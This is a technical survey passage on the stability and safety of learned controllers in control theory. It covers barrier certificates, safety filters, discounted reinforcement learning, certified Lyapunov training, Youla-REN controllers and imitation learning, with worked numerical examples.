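The car starts within 1 unit of the path, with a heading error of at most π/16. It must never be more than 5 units away or have a heading error above π/2. Zhao and colleagues trained two small networks together, one to steer and one to serve as a barrier certificate B. The certificate must have B ≤ 0 at every starting state, B > 0 at every forbidden state, and B decreasing wherever B = 0. A trajectory then cannot cross from negative to positive values of B. An automated solver proved that the trained networks met all three conditions.

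In a simulation that started 1 unit off the path, the car stayed within its bounds but had a large distance error over the 60 time units shown. The proof does not rule this out, since it constrains the motion only where B = 0. Training with a larger safety margin reduced the error, but it still settled above 0.5. Zhao and colleagues then added two terms to the training objective. One penalised nearly stopping away from the target, and the other penalised any motion at the target. With these terms, the simulated car converged to the path. They do not prove asymptotic stability, because a state that circled the target forever at a steady speed would satisfy both.

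### Safety filters that destabilise a stable loop

Engineers often add constraint safety to an existing controller with a safety filter. The filter passes on the controller's command if it satisfies the barrier condition, and otherwise substitutes the nearest input that does. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stable loop can become unstable when such a filter is added, even though the filter changes the command as little as possible. Even with a linear plant, two state variables and a single straight-line constraint, the filtered loop can diverge without ever violating the constraint.

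One example is a car whose sideslip, the angle between the direction it points and the direction it travels, must stay within 2°. The modelled car is stable at every speed without a controller, so the filter only adds corrective steering. At 10 m/s, the car returns to straight driving from every starting state. At 30 m/s and zero initial sideslip, it recovers only if its initial yaw rate, how fast it turns about its vertical axis, is between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside that range, the filter still keeps the sideslip within the limit, but it has to steer harder and harder, and the yaw rate grows without bound.

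The car has one input, the steering, and two state variables. While the filter is active, it uses the steering to control how close the sideslip comes to its limit, so the car's own dynamics determine the motion along the limit. This motion dies away below 12.9 m/s and grows above that speed. Control engineers call a constraint nonminimum phase when the motion along it grows, and they can check for this before installing a filter. The model's tyre forces never saturate, so its figures illustrate the mechanism and are not the limits of a real car.

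A filtered loop with three state variables can keep oscillating even when the motion along the constraint is stable. In an example from Kiss and colleagues, the loop is stable if the filter is always off or always on, but switching between the two sustains an oscillation. Every trajectory they computed from outside a narrow region around the equilibrium converged to that oscillation. As with the alternating loops described earlier, the two modes have no common quadratic Lyapunov function.

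### Stable but not safe

Asymptotic stability allows a trajectory to overshoot on its way to the equilibrium. In the exponential bound |xₜ| ≤ Cρᵗ|x₀|, the constant C can be arbitrarily large, and even C = 1 does not prevent a collision. Suppose the running example has bk = 2, so that the state is multiplied by −0.8 each step, and a wall occupies every position below −0.5. Without the wall, a state starting at 1 would pass through −0.8, 0.64 and −0.512 on its way to zero, but with the wall there it collides on the first step.

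A Lyapunov function helps show that a system is safe if one of its contours fits inside the permitted set. With V = x², any start with |x| ≤ 0.5 is safe in this example. This condition is stricter than necessary, since a start at 0.6 leads to −0.48 and also does not hit the wall.

Speeding up convergence can increase overshoot. When Zhao and colleagues required the Dubins car to keep moving until it was closer to its target, it settled sooner but overshot further. A controller that must both converge and limit overshoot therefore needs a proof of each property, or one proof that covers both.

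### Discounting and the loss of the stability guarantee

Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, quote Rudolf Kalman's 1960 complaint that engineers often assumed, "tacitly and incorrectly", that optimal control makes a system stable. The simplest counterexample is a cost that ignores the state. If the cost in the running example is only u², the best policy is to do nothing, which leaves the loop unstable.

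When the cost penalises every deviation, an undiscounted optimum does guarantee stability. Let c(x) be the cost of one step under the optimal policy and V(x) the total cost from state x onwards. In the running example, take c = x² + 10u². By definition, V(x) = c(x) + V(next x), so

V(next x) − V(x) = −c(x)

The total remaining cost falls at every step away from the equilibrium, which makes it a Lyapunov function.

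Reinforcement learning usually multiplies the cost of each later step by another factor γ below 1. There are practical reasons for this discount. Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, point out that under persistent noise every policy may have an infinite undiscounted cost, which leaves nothing to minimise. With the discount, V(x) = c(x) + γV(next x), and rearranging gives

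V(next x) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − c(x)] / γ

V now falls only if the cost of the current step exceeds (1 − γ)V. The optimal policies for the running example, with b = 1 and no disturbance, show where this condition fails.

| Discount factor γ | State multiplied by | Current cost c/x² | (1 − γ)V/x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.38 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 2.27 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 1.40 |
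| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| 0.3 | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.19 |

The loop becomes unstable when γ falls below about 0.59. At γ = 0.5, costs grow by a factor of 1.06² per step, but the discounted total remains finite because discounting halves the weight of each successive step. Starting from x = 1, the total is 2.73, compared with 3.57 for no control. The gain that was optimal without discounting stabilises the loop well, but its discounted cost is 4.53, which is worse than no control.

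*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves that, for linear plants with quadratic costs in continuous time, discounting gives the same value function as an undiscounted problem with a more stable plant. In discrete time, the design treats the plant as if it multiplied the state by √γ times its true factor. With γ = 0.5, a true factor of 1.2 becomes 0.85, so the controller is optimal for a plant that would settle without control.

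Even without the discount, some learning algorithms can find a solution that does not stabilise the plant. Many algorithms search for a function V that satisfies the Bellman equation, the relation between V(x) and V(next x) used above, with the input chosen to minimise the right-hand side. For a linear plant with n state variables, You and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, this equation has at least as many solutions as there are ways to choose n items from 2n, which is 924 for n = 6. Only one of these solutions stabilises the plant.

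The Bellman equation for the undiscounted running example has two solutions, V = 6.86x² and V = −1.46x². The policy derived from the negative solution multiplies the state by 1.40 at every step. A network trained only to reduce its error in this equation can therefore reach zero error and still produce an unstable loop. Total costs cannot be negative here, so restricting the network to positive functions excludes the negative solution. You et al. build this restriction into the network's architecture.

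### A plant that discounting destabilises

The running example is unstable without control, so a controller that does too little leaves it unstable. With more state variables, a discounted optimum can also destabilise a plant that was stable on its own. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give an example with two state variables:

x₁ → −0.97x₁ + 2u

x₂ → 3.88x₁ + 0.97x₂ − u

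The cost of each step is 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u². Without control, the plant has eigenvalues of 0.97 and −0.97, so it settles slowly. The optimal loop is stable when the discount factor γ is below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above 0.12. When γ is close to zero, the controller hardly acts and the plant settles by itself. In the unstable range, the controller acts mainly to reduce the cost of the next few steps, and the resulting feedback makes the state grow over the long run. Checking stability at only one small and one large discount factor would miss the unstable range.

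For a known linear plant, we can tell whether the closed loop is stable from its eigenvalues. A learning algorithm may have a good estimate of V but no model of the plant, so several authors have proposed stability tests based on V. De Brusse and colleagues compare three of these tests on this example.

| Test | Needed besides the cost, V and the policy | Discount factors certified as stable |
|---|---|---|
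| V itself must fall at every step | Nothing | 0.97 to 1 |
| New sufficient condition | How the input acts on the state | 0.30 to 1 |
| V plus a correction term must fall | The whole closed-loop matrix | Below 0.02 and above 0.12 |

The test that requires V itself to decrease applies the inequality derived above to every state. It is exact for one state variable, but here it rejects most of the stable range. The test with a correction term is exact, but it requires the closed-loop matrix, which is enough to compute the eigenvalues directly. This test is mainly useful in theory, because it shows that the discounted V can always be corrected to give a Lyapunov function when the loop is stable. In this example, each gain in accuracy requires more knowledge of the plant.

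A discount factor close enough to 1 restores stability for linear plants of this kind. Moldenhauer and colleagues prove a weaker result for nonlinear plants with random noise, which also covers policies that are only nearly optimal. As the discount factor approaches 1, the expected time to failure lengthens, and before failure the state keeps returning close to a target set with high probability.

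### Rewards averaged over many plants

Engineers often train learned controllers on a range of simulated plants so that the controllers tolerate parameter variation. The reward is then an average over the range, but stability has to hold for each plant. Suppose that b = 1 in 9,999 of 10,000 training episodes and b = 2 in the other. Each episode starts at x = 1, and its cost is the sum of x² over the start and ten further steps. A gain of k = 1.15 has an average cost of 1.006, while every fixed gain that stabilises both plants has an average cost above 1.011. Training on the average would therefore favour k = 1.15, even though the state of the rare plant then changes sign and grows by 10% at every step.

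Song and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated robot task. The robot had to press a peg against a surface at a chosen position and force, while the surface's shape and stiffness varied between episodes. A simple proportional controller with a suitable gain could do the task without error. Song and colleagues instead trained a neural controller with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their precautions against instability included a penalty on abrupt changes of input and training episodes of 8 seconds, although the peg could reach its goal in less than 2.

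They then tested the policy at intervals during training, each time on 8,000 trajectories of 16 seconds. Most trajectories ended close to the goal, but a few oscillated or drifted away. The share with a final error above 0.2 rose from 0.06% after 5,000 episodes to 0.14% after 6,000 and 0.85% after 9,000. The learning curve looked stable throughout, so someone watching only the average return would have missed this increase.

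Song and colleagues attribute the drift to the finite length of the episodes. A policy can hold the peg near the goal for 8 seconds and collect the reward even if the loop's equilibrium is elsewhere. The discount may have shortened the effective horizon further. At their setting of 0.99 per step and 500 steps per second, an error one second ahead has less than 1% of the weight of a present error, compared with the 90% it would have at ten steps per second.

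For comparison, Song and colleagues trained a second controller with a stability constraint, which limits how steeply the network's output may change with its inputs. None of its trajectories exceeded an error of 0.4, the main threshold in the test, and its return was somewhat better, at about −70 against −100. The difference was much larger on new plants, where they shifted the robot's time constants and the surface's shape by up to 50% and the surface's stiffness by up to 100%. Most trajectories of the unconstrained controller then missed the required accuracy, with force errors of up to about 2.5. With the constraint, only 8 in 8,000 had force errors above 0.1, and these were around 0.14. The constraint also made larger networks trainable. Learning with PPO alone collapsed when each layer had 256 neurons, while the constrained version still learned with 512 in the controller.

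The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but it covers only one simulated task and one algorithm, and Song and colleagues call the problem's frequency in other applications an open question. The constrained controller also had the advantage of a robot model, which was needed to derive its constraint. The constraint derived from the original parameters still worked on the shifted ones, so the model did not have to be exact. In their overview of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

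### Objections to stability as a goal

A stable system can return to the wrong equilibrium. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) shows that combining a barrier condition with a Lyapunov condition can create such equilibria at the edge of an obstacle, even with a linear plant and a single convex obstacle. A robot whose target lies behind a pillar may stop in front of the pillar and return to that spot whenever someone pushes it away.

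In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) find that these false equilibria lie where the original controller drives the state into the obstacle and the filter's correction cancels the motion. Choosing a different barrier function for the same set does not move them. For plants with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues prove that a bounded obstacle produces an odd number of false equilibria, and therefore at least one. If there is only one, it is a saddle point, which attracts only a thin set of starting states and is mostly harmless. But they also give an example with a non-convex obstacle where an attracting false equilibrium exists whichever stabilising controller the designer starts with.

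Better design removes some of these errors. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) modifies the optimisation to remove all false equilibria from the interior of the permitted set, though some can remain on its boundary. In the peg task, Song and colleagues gave the controller the accumulated error as an extra input. The accumulated error keeps changing while any error remains, so the loop cannot settle until the error is zero. This raised the return from about −1,000 to −100 even without the stability constraint. A stability requirement should therefore name the state the system must return to, and the designer has to check that the closed loop has its equilibrium there.

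Stability can be required even of machines that never settle at a fixed equilibrium, such as walking robots. *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning* (Quan, 2026) replaces the equilibrium with a set of desired states and requires the distance to that set to shrink to zero. For a walking robot, the set can be the repeating cycle of postures that makes up its gait. Incremental stability needs no target, and Song and colleagues derive their constraint from a condition of this kind.

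On randomly rough ground, a robot may not be able to achieve even a stable gait. Moldenhauer and colleagues cite a robot that is certain to fall eventually. Until then it keeps returning to particular walking postures, and the expected time before it falls is a meaningful measure of how well it walks. This repeated return is called recurrence. A set is recurrent if almost every trajectory revisits it infinitely often.

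Requiring stability may also reduce performance. In the running example with γ = 0.5, a gain of 0.21 brings the loop just inside the stable range and raises the discounted cost by 3.5%. Such a loop barely tolerates disturbances, as the earlier calculations showed, and a comfortable margin raises the cost further. The increase also depends on the design method. In their two-state example, de Brusse and colleagues looked for the stabilising gain closest to the optimal one, which raised the cost by less than 0.1% at every discount factor. A different method, which minimises a guaranteed upper bound on the cost, raised it by up to 30%. Much of the apparent loss from requiring stability can therefore come from cautious approximations in the design method. Stability does not always reduce performance, since the return of Song's peg controller improved.

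Finally, stability needs separate mention even though, as Quan notes, a stable policy is itself optimal for some cost under certain conditions, which control theorists study as inverse optimality. Without restrictions on the cost, every policy u = −kx is optimal for some cost, because it minimises (u + kx)², even when k is too small to stabilise the loop. With costs of the form x² + ru² and no discount, every optimal gain is stabilising, but these gains cover only the range from about 0.37 to 1.2, while the stable range runs from 0.2 to 2.2. A designer can thus obtain stability by choosing a suitable cost, but needs a stability analysis to know which costs are suitable.

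## How can a controller be trained to be stable?

Ordinary model-free reinforcement learning raises a controller's reward without checking whether the closed loop is stable, and the peg-pressing robot showed that a higher reward does not guarantee stability. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *React to Surprises*, using a simulated cart that balances a pole. Even after they searched for a good learning rate, standard neural networks trained from many random initialisations did not reliably become stabilising controllers. Costs jumped, even late in training, whenever an update produced a destabilising controller. The best network reached a low cost but became unstable when it ran for longer than a training episode.

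Slow instability is hard to detect in short training episodes. A deviation that grows by 1% a step reaches only 1.6 times its initial size after 50 steps, but 53 times after 400. Longer episodes would reveal this instability but still miss one that grows more slowly. Designers therefore build stability into the training. They can train a Lyapunov function alongside the controller, search only among controllers that stabilise the plant for every parameter setting, or copy an expert that already stabilises it.

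### Training a controller together with a Lyapunov function

The designer picks a box of states around the equilibrium and trains two networks, one for the controller and one for V. The aim is that every state in the box with V(x) below a threshold ρ satisfies two conditions:

V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and the next x is still in the box

Here κ is a small positive number that sets the rate of convergence. The architecture can ensure that V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. If the two conditions hold, the set V < ρ lies inside the region of attraction.

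With V = x², κ = 0.01 and ρ = 2.5, the running example has a counterexample at x = 1.55. Even the largest input allowed, 0.3, leaves the state at 1.56, so V rises from 2.40 to 2.43. No controller can push harder, so training can remove this counterexample only by shrinking the claimed region. Lowering ρ to 2.1 is enough. At a counterexample where the input is below its limit, training can change the controller instead.

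Early methods alternated between searching for states that violate the stability conditions and retraining to reduce the violation at those states, until the search found no more. A formal verifier then had to confirm the result, because the search could have missed violations at states it never tried. In 2019 Chang, Roohi and Gao searched for counterexamples with a logic solver. Others later used mixed-integer programming, and by 2023 researchers were using gradient ascent on the violation, which is much faster. One 2023 study reported a certified controller for a vertical-takeoff drone that moves in two dimensions. Later researchers found an error in the study's implementation, and the training no longer worked after they fixed it.

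Training on individual states can also leave networks that a verifier can hardly analyse, even when it removes every counterexample that the search finds. The best method of 2024, by Yang and colleagues, needed 8.9 hours to verify one planar quadrotor. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that such training typically needs specially designed initial networks.

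### Certified training

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on regions of states instead of individual points. Their method, CT-BaB, uses a verifier to compute an upper bound on the violation of the Lyapunov conditions over a whole box of states. If the bound is zero or less, every state in the box satisfies the conditions. The bound is differentiable with respect to the networks' parameters, so gradient descent can lower it directly.

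Bounds over large boxes are loose. In the running example without the input limit, let k = 1 and V = x², and consider all x from 0.5 to 1. The crudest method bounds 1.2x and −x separately, between 0.6 and 1.2 and between −1 and −0.5. Their sum then lies between −0.4 and 0.7, so V is at most 0.49 after the step. Since V is at least 0.25 before the step, the upper bound on its change is +0.24, even though V falls everywhere in the box. Splitting the box at 0.75 gives upper bounds of −0.09 and −0.36, which prove the decrease. Practical verifiers get tighter bounds by tracking how such terms depend on each other, but they also benefit from splitting.

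CT-BaB therefore splits boxes during training. After each pass through the data, it halves every box that still fails, along whichever dimension lowers the training loss most. The loss has one term for each box's bound and another for the worst violation that a gradient search finds in the box. The second term removes most real counterexamples early, so the rest of training can go toward tightening the bounds. A third term penalises V at random states when too few of them lie in the claimed region. Without it, training could satisfy the conditions by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere.

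For a planar quadrotor with a fully measured state, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million in an hour and a half of training. Across all the systems Shi and colleagues tested, at least 94% of the final boxes passed without further splitting, and a separate verifier split the rest until every model passed. The table compares the sizes of the certified regions with those of the best earlier ones. Sizes are estimated volumes in each system's own units, so they are comparable only within a row.

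| System | State dimensions | Earlier region | CT-BaB region | Share of the box | Verification time, earlier and CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 187 | 458 | 79% | 25 s, 2.2 s |
| Vehicle following a path, tight steering limit | 2 | 10.5 | 14.0 | 39% | 34 s, 3.6 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.037 | 1.35 | 8% | 2.2 min, 2.7 s |
| Vertical take-off drone | 6 | none | 47 | 0.9% | none, 16 s |
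| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 3.3 | 54 | 1% | 1.1 h, 49 s |
| Planar quadrotor, partly measured | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 8.9 h, 0.8 h |

The last region has 164 times the volume of its predecessor, but in eight dimensions that makes it only about 1.9 times wider in each direction. Part of the decline in the shares is due to geometry, since even the largest ellipsoid that fits in a box fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 8% in six and 1.6% in eight. The short verification times depend on giving the verifier the boxes from training. Without them, it had not finished verifying the eight-dimensional quadrotor after 12 hours.

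CT-BaB needs the plant's equations, and its certificate applies only to them. If the real quadrotor is 10% heavier than the modelled one, the proof no longer covers it. Li and colleagues give a version of the conditions that allows for bounded disturbances, but each disturbance adds a dimension to the box, and the number of dimensions is already the main obstacle. Verification can also fail after training. Shi and colleagues then suggest training for longer, but that may not help when the state has too many dimensions.

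### Controllers that are stable for every parameter setting

A designer can avoid having to verify stability separately by searching only among stable controllers. The Youla construction, which dates from the 1970s, does this by adding a learned correction to a controller that already stabilises the plant. The correction responds only to the differences between the sensors' measurements and a model's predictions.

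In the running example, start from the stabilising rule u = −x. The model predicts each state from the previous state and input, so the surprise is

sₜ = xₜ − (1.2xₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁) = wₜ₋₁

With an exact model, the surprise is simply the last gust. Let the controller be uₜ = −xₜ + θsₜ, where training sets θ. The closed loop becomes

xₜ₊₁ = 0.2xₜ + wₜ + θwₜ₋₁

The parameter θ multiplies only past gusts, so it cannot affect stability. For gusts of at most W, the state eventually stays within 1.25(1 + |θ|)W for any θ, so a poor choice makes the response large but not unbounded. If the correction were θx instead of θs, the loop would be stable only for θ between −1.2 and 0.8.

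Training can still produce a good controller. Setting θ = −0.2 cancels the lingering effect of each gust, and once the starting deviation has faded, the loop behaves as it would with k = 1.2, the best available gain for rejecting gusts.

A neural network with memory can replace θ if the network is itself stable. For a single memory variable m, the rule mₜ₊₁ = tanh(θ)mₜ + sₜ guarantees this, since tanh θ always lies between −1 and 1. Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) extend the idea to large networks, and can also keep the network's Lipschitz constant below a chosen value. Barbara and colleagues call a controller with a REN in place of θ a Youla-REN. Ordinary gradient descent can train it, because every parameter setting gives a stable loop on the modelled plant. This guarantee covers each fixed setting, but not necessarily changes to the parameters while the machine runs.

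When the sensors measure only part of the state, an observer must make the predictions. The theory then assumes that the base controller makes the loop incrementally stable, that the observer's error fades, and that the observer matches the plant exactly when there are no disturbances. For linear plants, and for nonlinear plants with a fully measured state, the Youla form covers exactly the controllers that make the loop incrementally stable with responses that vary smoothly with disturbances.

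Incremental stability can fail when the plant is nonlinear, only partly measured and subject to unknown disturbances. Barbara and colleagues show this with the plant

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5|xₜ| + uₜ + wₜ

and a steep correction. Under a constant disturbance of 2, simulations from two starting points settled into different motions and never came together. Both stayed bounded, however. In general, the trajectories stay in a tube around the undisturbed one, with a width proportional to the largest disturbance.

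### When the model is wrong

An error in the model restores the feedback path that the construction had removed. If b is 1.1 in the running example but the model assumes 1, the surprise becomes wₜ₋₁ + 0.1uₜ₋₁, which depends on the controller's own earlier input. The loop is then stable only for θ between −5 and about 8.3. To guarantee stability over a range of plants, the designer has to use the small-gain condition to limit how strongly the correction responds. Setting this limit requires a bound on how strongly an added input can affect the surprises for any plant in the range.

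Barbara and colleagues tested this on a linear cart and pole whose pole mass could range from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. They designed the base controller for 0.2 kg, with a Kalman filter tuned to keep the loop stable over the whole range, and trained on batches of 64 random masses. For comparison, they trained an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, with no stability constraint. Its output was also added to that of the base controller, but it read the raw measurements. The LSTM did well for most masses but became unstable for the lightest poles. Its simulated motion stayed close to the Youla-REN's within the training horizon and diverged afterwards.

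In runs eight times as long as the training episodes, the Youla-REN stayed stable for every mass tested. Its cost was very close to that of a fixed LQG controller designed for the true mass. An LQG controller designed for 0.2 kg and a Youla controller with a linear correction both did worse. Barbara and colleagues infer that the nonlinear network can learn to adapt to the mass through its memory, without changing its parameters.

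They also removed parts of the design one at a time, always keeping the stability guarantee. With a linear correction, the cost levelled off much higher. Removing a filter that let the correction act strongly at high frequencies and weakly at low ones also raised the cost. Feeding the correction raw measurements instead of surprises raised it the most. An added input affects the measurements much more than the surprises, so the small-gain condition requires a far weaker correction when it uses measurements. By their settings, the version that used surprises could have roughly 200 times the gain.

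In another experiment, the cost penalised only the control input, so it didn't encourage stability. The Youla-REN reduced the cost below the base controller's and kept the loop stable. A further experiment used Doyle's plant, where the optimal controller has almost no margin. Networks that took raw measurements as input often destabilised the plant during training, and two that looked stable over the 100-second horizon diverged in longer runs. The Youla-REN came close to the optimal cost and remained stable throughout. However, its stability guarantee assumes an exact model of the plant, and a controller close to the optimal one may be about as sensitive to a 1% change in input strength.

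### Groups of machines that exchange messages

In a group of robots, the links between robots also appear and disappear. *Distributed Control of Network Systems in the Space of Stabilizing Graph Neural Network Policies* (Cao and Furieri, 2025) uses graph neural networks, in which each robot combines messages from its neighbours using the same learned weights. The same controller can therefore run on groups of different sizes.

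They split each correction into a magnitude and a direction. The magnitude comes from a stable network that receives only reconstructed disturbances, much like the surprises above. The direction may depend on the states in any way, but its size never exceeds 1. In the running example, such a controller is

uₜ = −xₜ + mₜDₜ, with mₜ = 0.5mₜ₋₁ + 0.5|sₜ|

If gusts never exceed W, m eventually stays within W and the state stays within 2.5W, however D varies between −1 and 1. When the gusts stop, m fades and the direction no longer matters.

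The group must already be stable or have simple local controllers that stabilise it, and the designer needs a model to reconstruct the disturbances. Cao and Furieri prove that finite changes in the communication links or the learned weights cannot destabilise the loop, even if the network is untrained. Their theorem assumes that the disturbances eventually die out. They also bound the difference between trajectories before and after such a change. This bound is loose, since it stays above zero even when nothing changes. Its proof also applies the plant's gain to the difference between two trajectories. For a nonlinear plant, this requires an incremental gain, which is a stronger assumption than the finite gain stated in the theorem. The stability result does not need this step.

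Cao and Furieri trained controllers on simulated groups of five robots, which had to reach assigned targets without colliding, and tested them on groups of up to ten. Before any training, their controller brought the groups to rest, while a plain graph network left them unstable. After training, the robots controlled by the plain network still oscillated around their targets.

| Robots in the group | Reward per robot, stable design | Reward per robot, plain graph network |
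|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.8 | 40.7 |
| 7 | 53.0 | 38.2 |
| 10 | 50.3 | 35.2 |

When the group doubled in size, the stable design's reward per robot fell by 8%. The plain network had neither the base controller nor the limit on magnitude, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The guarantee does not cover collisions, which the reward only penalised.

### Copying a stable expert

Imitation learning trains a network on recorded states and the actions that an expert, human or automatic, took in them. It needs no reward and no model of the plant. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small copying errors can grow exponentially, even when the expert stabilises the plant and the plant is stable without control.

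Their argument uses two plants that the learner cannot tell apart. One instance has two state variables and two inputs:

Plant A: x → 1.4x + 0.6y + u₁,  y → −0.6x + 0.2y + u₂

Plant B: x → −0.9x + 0.6y + u₁,  y → 0.2y + u₂

Both plants are stable without control. In plant A, the expert uses u₁ = −1.4x − 0.6y and u₂ = 0.6x. In plant B, it uses u₁ = 0.9x − 0.6y and u₂ = 0. In both plants, the closed loop sets x to 0 and multiplies y by 0.2 at each step.

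Suppose every demonstration starts with x = 0. Then x stays at 0, and both plants produce the same recordings, with u₁ = −0.6y and u₂ = 0. Near the equilibrium, a smooth policy that matches these recordings has the form u₁ = ax − 0.6y, where the recordings do not determine a. In plant A, each step multiplies x by 1.4 + a, so stability requires a to lie between −2.4 and −0.4. In plant B, the factor is a − 0.9, so a must lie between −0.1 and 1.9. No value of a stabilizes both plants. The best compromise, a = −0.25, lets the magnitude of x grow by 15% per step in either plant, so a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

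Plant A is stable on its own because a positive x drives y negative, which then pulls x back. The expert's input cancels the effect of y on x and replaces it with a direct correction, −1.4x. The copy reproduces the cancellation but not the correction, which never appeared in the data.

The full proof adds a region of states where the expert follows a nonlinear rule that the demonstrations determine only up to an error ε. This error causes the initial deviation in x. Over H steps, the worst-case error in operation grows at least in proportion to 1.05ᴴε, up to a ceiling that depends on the policy's smoothness. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result holds for any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy based only on the current state, with or without random noise of a fixed distribution. This includes offline reinforcement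 learning, which also learns from recorded data.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a plant of this kind. As training went on, the copy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in operation rose. Random inputs did better in the long run than any of the learned policies, because the plant was stable on its own and the effects of those inputs did not accumulate.

### Action chunks and richer demonstrations

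One remedy is to have the policy choose several actions at once and carry them out before observing the state again. Robotics researchers call this action chunking. It helps here because the copied feedback doesn't interfere with the plant's natural stability during a chunk.

The two plants above show the effect. Take a policy that ignores x and plans its inputs as the expert would for the current y. In plant B, x shrinks for any chunk length. In plant A the result depends on the length:

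| Actions per chunk | Change in x over one chunk in plant A | Equivalent change per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.40 | +40% |
| 4 | × 1.64 | +13% |
| 8 | × 1.17 | +2% |
| 12 | × 0.69 | −3% |

With ten or more actions per chunk, the same policy stabilises both plants. In the simulations of Simchowitz and colleagues, chunks of four and eight actions reduced the error and stopped it from growing exponentially. A diffusion policy, which draws its actions from a learned distribution that can change shape with the state, also did better than plain copying. These results show that the remedies work on this family of plants, but they do not prove that chunking works in general.

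With chunking, the machine cannot respond to a gust until the chunk ends. Chunking also depends on a plant that is stable without control. The plant in the running example is not, and a deviation grows more than fourfold during eight steps without feedback. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for unstable plants, errors can double at every step under any policy learned only from demonstrations, provided that the state has enough dimensions for the length of the task. This holds even if the policy uses the whole history of measurements.

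Starting some demonstrations with x away from zero would remove the ambiguity, because the recordings would then show how the expert corrects x. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the expert's states are spread smoothly over a region, and both expert and copy are smooth, plain copying works once the copying error is small enough. The bound on the error in operation then grows only in proportion to the number of steps. This holds even for plants that are unstable without control, as long as the expert stabilises them. Adding random noise to the expert's inputs can spread the states in this way if the inputs can push the state in every direction. Another option is to let the copy run and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, but the expert must be available during training.

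### Model knowledge, performance and remaining proof

| Method | Knowledge of the plant | Cost in performance | Left to prove after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | Full equations | Hardly measured; the certified region may be small | The Lyapunov conditions over the whole box |
| Youla-REN | A stabilising controller and an accurate observer | Small in tests; grows with the uncertainty allowed for | A gain bound that covers the real plant |
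| Stable graph networks | A stable or stabilised group and a model | None seen in the one task tested | That the model is accurate enough |
| Imitation | Demonstrations only | At best about the expert's performance | Stability of the copy's closed loop |

Of these methods, only certified training does not need a stabilising controller to start from. Shi and colleagues judged their controllers by region size and verification time, so their results do not show whether the controllers use little energy or settle quickly. The Youla-REN experiments measured control performance directly, but each started from an existing base controller, and designing one may take most of the work for a machine that nobody yet knows how to stabilise.

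Training a controller by imitation requires the least knowledge, but more remains to be proved than with other methods. Schoellig and colleagues list only constraint satisfaction as its representative guarantee. Designers can obtain it by leaving a margin for copying errors or by projecting the network's output onto permitted actions. Without a model, any further evidence must come from test runs, which can support at most a probabilistic claim.

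A designer who knows the plant can instead restrict the copy to policies that stabilise the plant. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the total copying error, where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant and deviations in the copy's closed loop shrink by a factor ρ per step, with overshoot C. The bound holds if the cost of each step changes no faster than the state and input do. For the running example with k = 1, the multiplier is 3.75, however long the machine runs.

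## How is stability proved for a neural-network controller?

A proof of stability has to cover a whole region of states, because a trained controller can behave well at every tested state and still fail at an untested one. Lyapunov's direct method turns the proof into an inequality that must hold at every state in the region. Software can check the inequality by dividing the region into boxes and checking each one.

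### The inequality to check

Let g(x) be the state that follows x under the trained controller. As in certified training, the designer has a candidate Lyapunov function V, a box B, a threshold ρ and a rate κ. Li and colleagues show that it is enough if every state x in B satisfies at least one of two conditions:

V(x) ≥ ρ

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is in B

A state in B with V below ρ fails the upper condition, so it must satisfy the lower one. This means that V drops by at least the fraction κ and the next state is still in B. That state also has V below ρ, so the same reasoning applies, and V keeps shrinking towards zero. Every starting state in B with V below ρ therefore belongs to the region of attraction.

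Verifiers work on boxes, but the contours of V are curved, so the upper condition exempts the parts of the box outside the contour V = ρ. In the running example with inputs limited to 0.3, k = 1 and V = x², a check of the decrease over the whole box |x| ≤ 1.6 must fail because V increases where |x| > 1.5. Setting ρ = 1.96 excludes states with |x| > 1.4, and the check then succeeds for κ = 0.02.

The requirement that g(x) stay in B is easy to overlook. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use a test system that shows why it matters:

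dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂

They find a function V that decreases throughout the box where x₁ and x₂ lie between −10 and 10. But a trajectory that starts at (10, 10) leaves the box immediately, and x₁ climbs to about 8,100 before the trajectory comes back. It comes back because this system converges from every starting point. Another system could have the same equations inside the box, and so pass the same check, but diverge outside it.

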